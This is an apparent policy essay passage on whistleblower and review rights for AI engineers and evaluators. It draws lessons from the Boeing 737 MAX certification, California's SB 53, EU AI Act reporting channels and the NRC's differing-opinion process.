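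An organisation may normally make only one super-complaint every six months. This limits Ofcom's workload but could delay a complaint about a new and urgent danger. Organisations can avoid the limit by complaining jointly, because it then applies only to the one that leads. Three eligible organisations that took turns to lead could make six complaints a year, as long as they did not repeat earlier complaints.

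Publishing the reasons for refusals lets outsiders see whether a screening rule keeps excluding the same kind of harm. Publication also takes staff time and can damage a company that has done nothing wrong. TikTok asked for advance notice and a chance to request redactions before Ofcom published anything. Ofcom declined to promise this in every case because doing so would delay its responses.

Reasons for a dismissal also help complainants decide whether to ask for a second reading. If the authority reread 50 of its 1,900 dismissed complaints at random, it would find none of the eight serious ones about four times in five. The people who made those eight have a much better idea of which complaints to reread. Letting complainants ask for a second reading by different staff would answer the NRC petitioners' objection and cost much less than a lawsuit. If one in ten asked and each reading took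 three hours, the authority would spend about $86,000 a year.

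## Escalation rights for technical staff and outside experts

The people who build and test an AI model may know something is wrong long before anyone outside the company does. An engineer may know that the design has changed since the last safety review. An evaluator may know that a test was too easy, or that a model that scored 79% against a threshold of 80% would probably have reached 80% with another day's preparation. What they know doesn't affect whether the model meets the threshold.

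The law can bar employers from punishing technical staff and outside experts for raising a concern. It can also give them the power to open a review, which requires someone to examine the concern and answer it. Without that power, a protected engineer may keep their job but get no answer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Two reports explain how the software got through certification. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of specialists from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine non-US aviation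 authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. The software could move the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found poor handling near a stall at low speed, two senior managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it could now keep moving it for more than nine seconds, up from just over two.

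Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. But in a simulator test in 2012, one of its own pilots had taken more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic".

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion of MCAS to low speeds. Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly informed the FAA of the change, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. Both accounts may be true. Separate groups at the FAA received fragments of information about MCAS, and nobody there reassessed the system as a whole.

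A label also helped to keep MCAS from closer scrutiny. In 2013, Boeing employees feared that emphasising it as a new function would have a "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

The safety analysis made the software's reliability target easier to meet. The probability of a failure that Boeing classed as hazardous could be no more than one in 10 million. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the analysis multiplied the probability of a failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions. The system itself could therefore fail with a probability of one in 10,000 and still pass. The reviewers said this was not standard in the industry. An engineer who knew that MCAS now worked at low speeds would have had good reason to ask whether the one-in-1,000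 figure still applied.

### What Boeing's engineers asked

Some engineers did raise doubts, as emails that the House committee obtained show.

| Date | Question | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2015 | Could the failure of a single sensor mislead MCAS, or does something check the data? | Boeing kept the single-sensor design |
| 15 June 2016 | What happens if the sensor data are wrong? | A colleague said MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash |
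| 16 June 2016 | Is it a safety issue that MCAS kept undoing a test pilot's adjustments? | A colleague thought not, except that a pilot could fight the software and end up badly out of trim |

At a meeting on 22 June, Boeing's staff concluded that there was "no real requirement violation" and no need to redesign MCAS to handle faulty data. They expected other systems to react to such a failure, and Boeing later said its experts had thought pilots could manage it with familiar techniques.

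The engineer who asked the question in December was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who checked compliance on the FAA's behalf. The House committee found that the concerns never reached the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, representatives first had to try to resolve a problem inside the company's own certification organisation. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand a documented method of showing compliance, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation. If a concern has to go through three layers like this and each forwards 70% of serious concerns, about a third reach the regulator.

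Fear probably discouraged some representatives too. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Four representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did. If each of four people independently has a 20% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 59%. Raising each person's chance to 40% increases it to 87%. But colleagues who fear the same employer are likely to stay silent together, which would lower both figures.

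The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This is expert judgement rather than proof, and the investigators made it already knowing which questions had mattered. The emails do not show how many other worries about the 737 MAX turned out to be harmless.

Better access to the FAA might also have achieved little. In 2013, one authorised representative approved the plan to play down MCAS. Of the FAA employees who answered a draft safety survey, 49% believed that the agency would not address safety concerns. The House committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing.

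### What SB 53 protects

An AI engineer in California with similar doubts could turn to SB 53. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee from retaliation for reporting a violation, such as a company's failure to report a critical safety incident, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of the company's own safety framework. These reports do not require a minimum number of deaths. An OpenAI employee who agreed with the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex could have reported the alleged breach whatever their job. But this protection is less useful when the framework is vague, because an employee will struggle to identify a breach.

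For dangers that break no law, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe there is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The danger must also result from a catastrophic risk, so the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage also applies.

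The Institute for Law & AI fears that these conditions will deter employees from reporting, because the harm from a new kind of AI risk is very hard to estimate. A danger to 49 people would not count, whereas New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, calls the threshold arbitrary and expects companies to fight over each term in court. Luskin also notes that the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial regulation law, has no monetary threshold for protection.

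Each 737 MAX crash killed far more than 50 people, but in June 2016 the engineers had only flight-test data, some questions about a sensor and a colleague's assurance that the software would shut down. They would have struggled to describe a specific danger on that scale. An AI engineer would also have to connect the fault to one of the kinds of catastrophe that SB 53 lists.

Luskin argues that whistleblowers would need more than a good-faith belief. The Institute for Law & AI says that the "reasonable cause to believe" standard generally favours whistleblowers and that California already uses it. The institute is more persuasive because an employee does not have to prove the danger, although the belief must still concern a catastrophe.

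The two also disagree about who counts as a covered employee. Luskin considers the definition narrow. The institute thinks it probably includes most staff whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a safety team or even part of one. On either reading, the law leaves out contractors and outside evaluators, although AI companies often rely on them to test dangerous models. An evaluator who depends on a company for access therefore has no protection and no power to open a review.

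SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must tell the employee every month what they have done about a report, and update their officers and directors every quarter. The Institute for Law & AI welcomes these requirements but points out that an employee can use the channel in good faith and still be unprotected from retaliation if the company identifies them, because that protection requires reasonable cause.

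If a company retaliates, SB 53 lets a covered employee seek an injunction and shifts the burden of proof in the employee's favour. But the state can fine the company only $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the act. The Institute for Law & AI also finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when a danger involves no illegal conduct, so even an employee who meets every condition cannot make the state open a review.

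### Other reporting channels

In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool that lets people report suspected breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office, anonymously if they wish. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting such breaches. The directive covers contractors as well as employees, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it extends to family members, who may work in the same industry.

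The directive's definition of a breach is useful against threshold gaming because it includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. An employee might therefore report a company that used distillation solely to stay under 10^25 FLOP, even if the company had counted its compute correctly. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when there is such a danger. The AI Act does not oblige the AI Office to open an investigation when it receives a report.

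US Senator Charles Grassley proposed an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, without requiring a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. It would also void agreements that force whistleblowers into private arbitration. The bill was still a proposal when Luskin wrote in October 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

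Some developers had internal reporting channels before SB 53 required them. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff anonymously report possible breaches to its Responsible Scaling Officer. The policy normally required a comprehensive assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, but the officer could order one at any time. A worried employee could therefore get a review opened by persuading the officer, even if the model had met neither trigger.

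That arrangement works badly if the concern is about the person who receives it. The Institute for Law & AI similarly points out that SB 53 does not stop a company from putting an executive whom employees might want to report in charge of its reporting channel. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of a Risk Report, would be a more independent recipient.

### Powers to open a review

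The AI Act gives a panel of independent scientists a formal way to call for a review. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission may then demand information from the provider or evaluate the model.

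The panel needs only a suspicion to issue an alert, so it can act before anyone is hurt and even if a model's training compute is below the threshold. The Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it does not have to. The panel's members must also be independent of AI providers, so they will usually know less about a company's models than its engineers do. They can ask the Commission to request information from a company, but they have to know what to ask for. Employees' reports to the AI Office could help if the office shares them with the panel.

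The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, gives its own staff a stronger power. An employee who disagrees with a draft decision can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion", according to an NRC poster on the two procedures. The agency then appoints a panel to examine the disagreement and report to a senior manager. The process also allows appeals (NRC, 2023).

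| Route | Who can use it | What they need | Must someone review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 report of a danger | Covered employees | Reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | No |
| Qualified alert | The EU's scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | No |
| Differing professional opinion | NRC employees and contractors | A reasoned disagreement with the agency's position | Yes |

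A Boeing engineer with a right like that of staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could have challenged the decision not to redesign MCAS without first proving that the system would kill anyone. But the NRC's procedure covers a regulator's own decisions, so an AI law would have to extend the right to staff at private companies.

Even when a review is guaranteed, the decision may not change. At the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for ten days with only one working generator, but the owner asked for 21 days and then 62, and the NRC agreed. NRC staff challenged this by filing differing professional opinions. Lochbaum (2017) gives his view of the agency's answer in the subtitle of *NRC's Decision Making*, "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong".

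Staff may also face reprisals for using the procedure. In January 2018, the NRC circulated a 100-page internal study of reprisals, written by Renee Pedersen. *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) bases its conclusion on that study. In a chilled work environment, Utility Dive explains, employees believe that raising important concerns will have negative consequences for them. Lochbaum wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the NRC, but Pedersen had managed both procedures for many years. Congress later required the NRC to report on how it was carrying out the follow-up work.

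### Trade secrets, delay and mistaken alarms

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping model weights and training methods secret, and an employee who publishes them could help competitors or criminals. Confidential reports to a regulator reduce this risk. US trade secrets law gives people immunity for revealing a secret in confidence to a government official, but only when the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law cannot safely rely on this immunity. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to block protected reports by covered employees, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the law does not require the state to keep the employee's identity confidential.

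Delay can be expensive for a company. Non-concurrences at the NRC have historically taken 59 business days, or nearly 12 weeks, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*. A review of that length, opened at the start of Palo Verde's 62 days, would have ended about three weeks after they ran out. At Boeing, a review opened on the day of the June 2016 meeting would have ended in mid-September, almost six months before the FAA certified the aircraft. Reviews are therefore much less disruptive if staff can request them while a design is still changing. An AI developer that releases new models every few months has less time to spare, but a right to open a review need not include a right to stop the release. The company could continue working while reviewers examined the concern, and a regulator could order a pause if their early findings were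 serious.

Most concerns will probably be mistaken or minor, but by the earlier cost rule, a cheap check is still worthwhile if it has even a small chance of preventing a serious accident. Fully reviewing every concern would cost far more. An employee who expected to lose their job could also raise a weak concern to gain legal protection.

Congress has told the NRC that differing opinions should affect its schedules only in proportion to their importance for safety, and the American Nuclear Society reports that the agency has introduced target timelines. This is sensible, but someone has to judge how important a concern is before it has been reviewed. In June 2016, Boeing's own experts and pilots made that judgement about MCAS and decided it needed no redesign. Engineers who had not worked on the software and did not answer to its managers would have been better placed to decide whether the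 concern deserved a full review.
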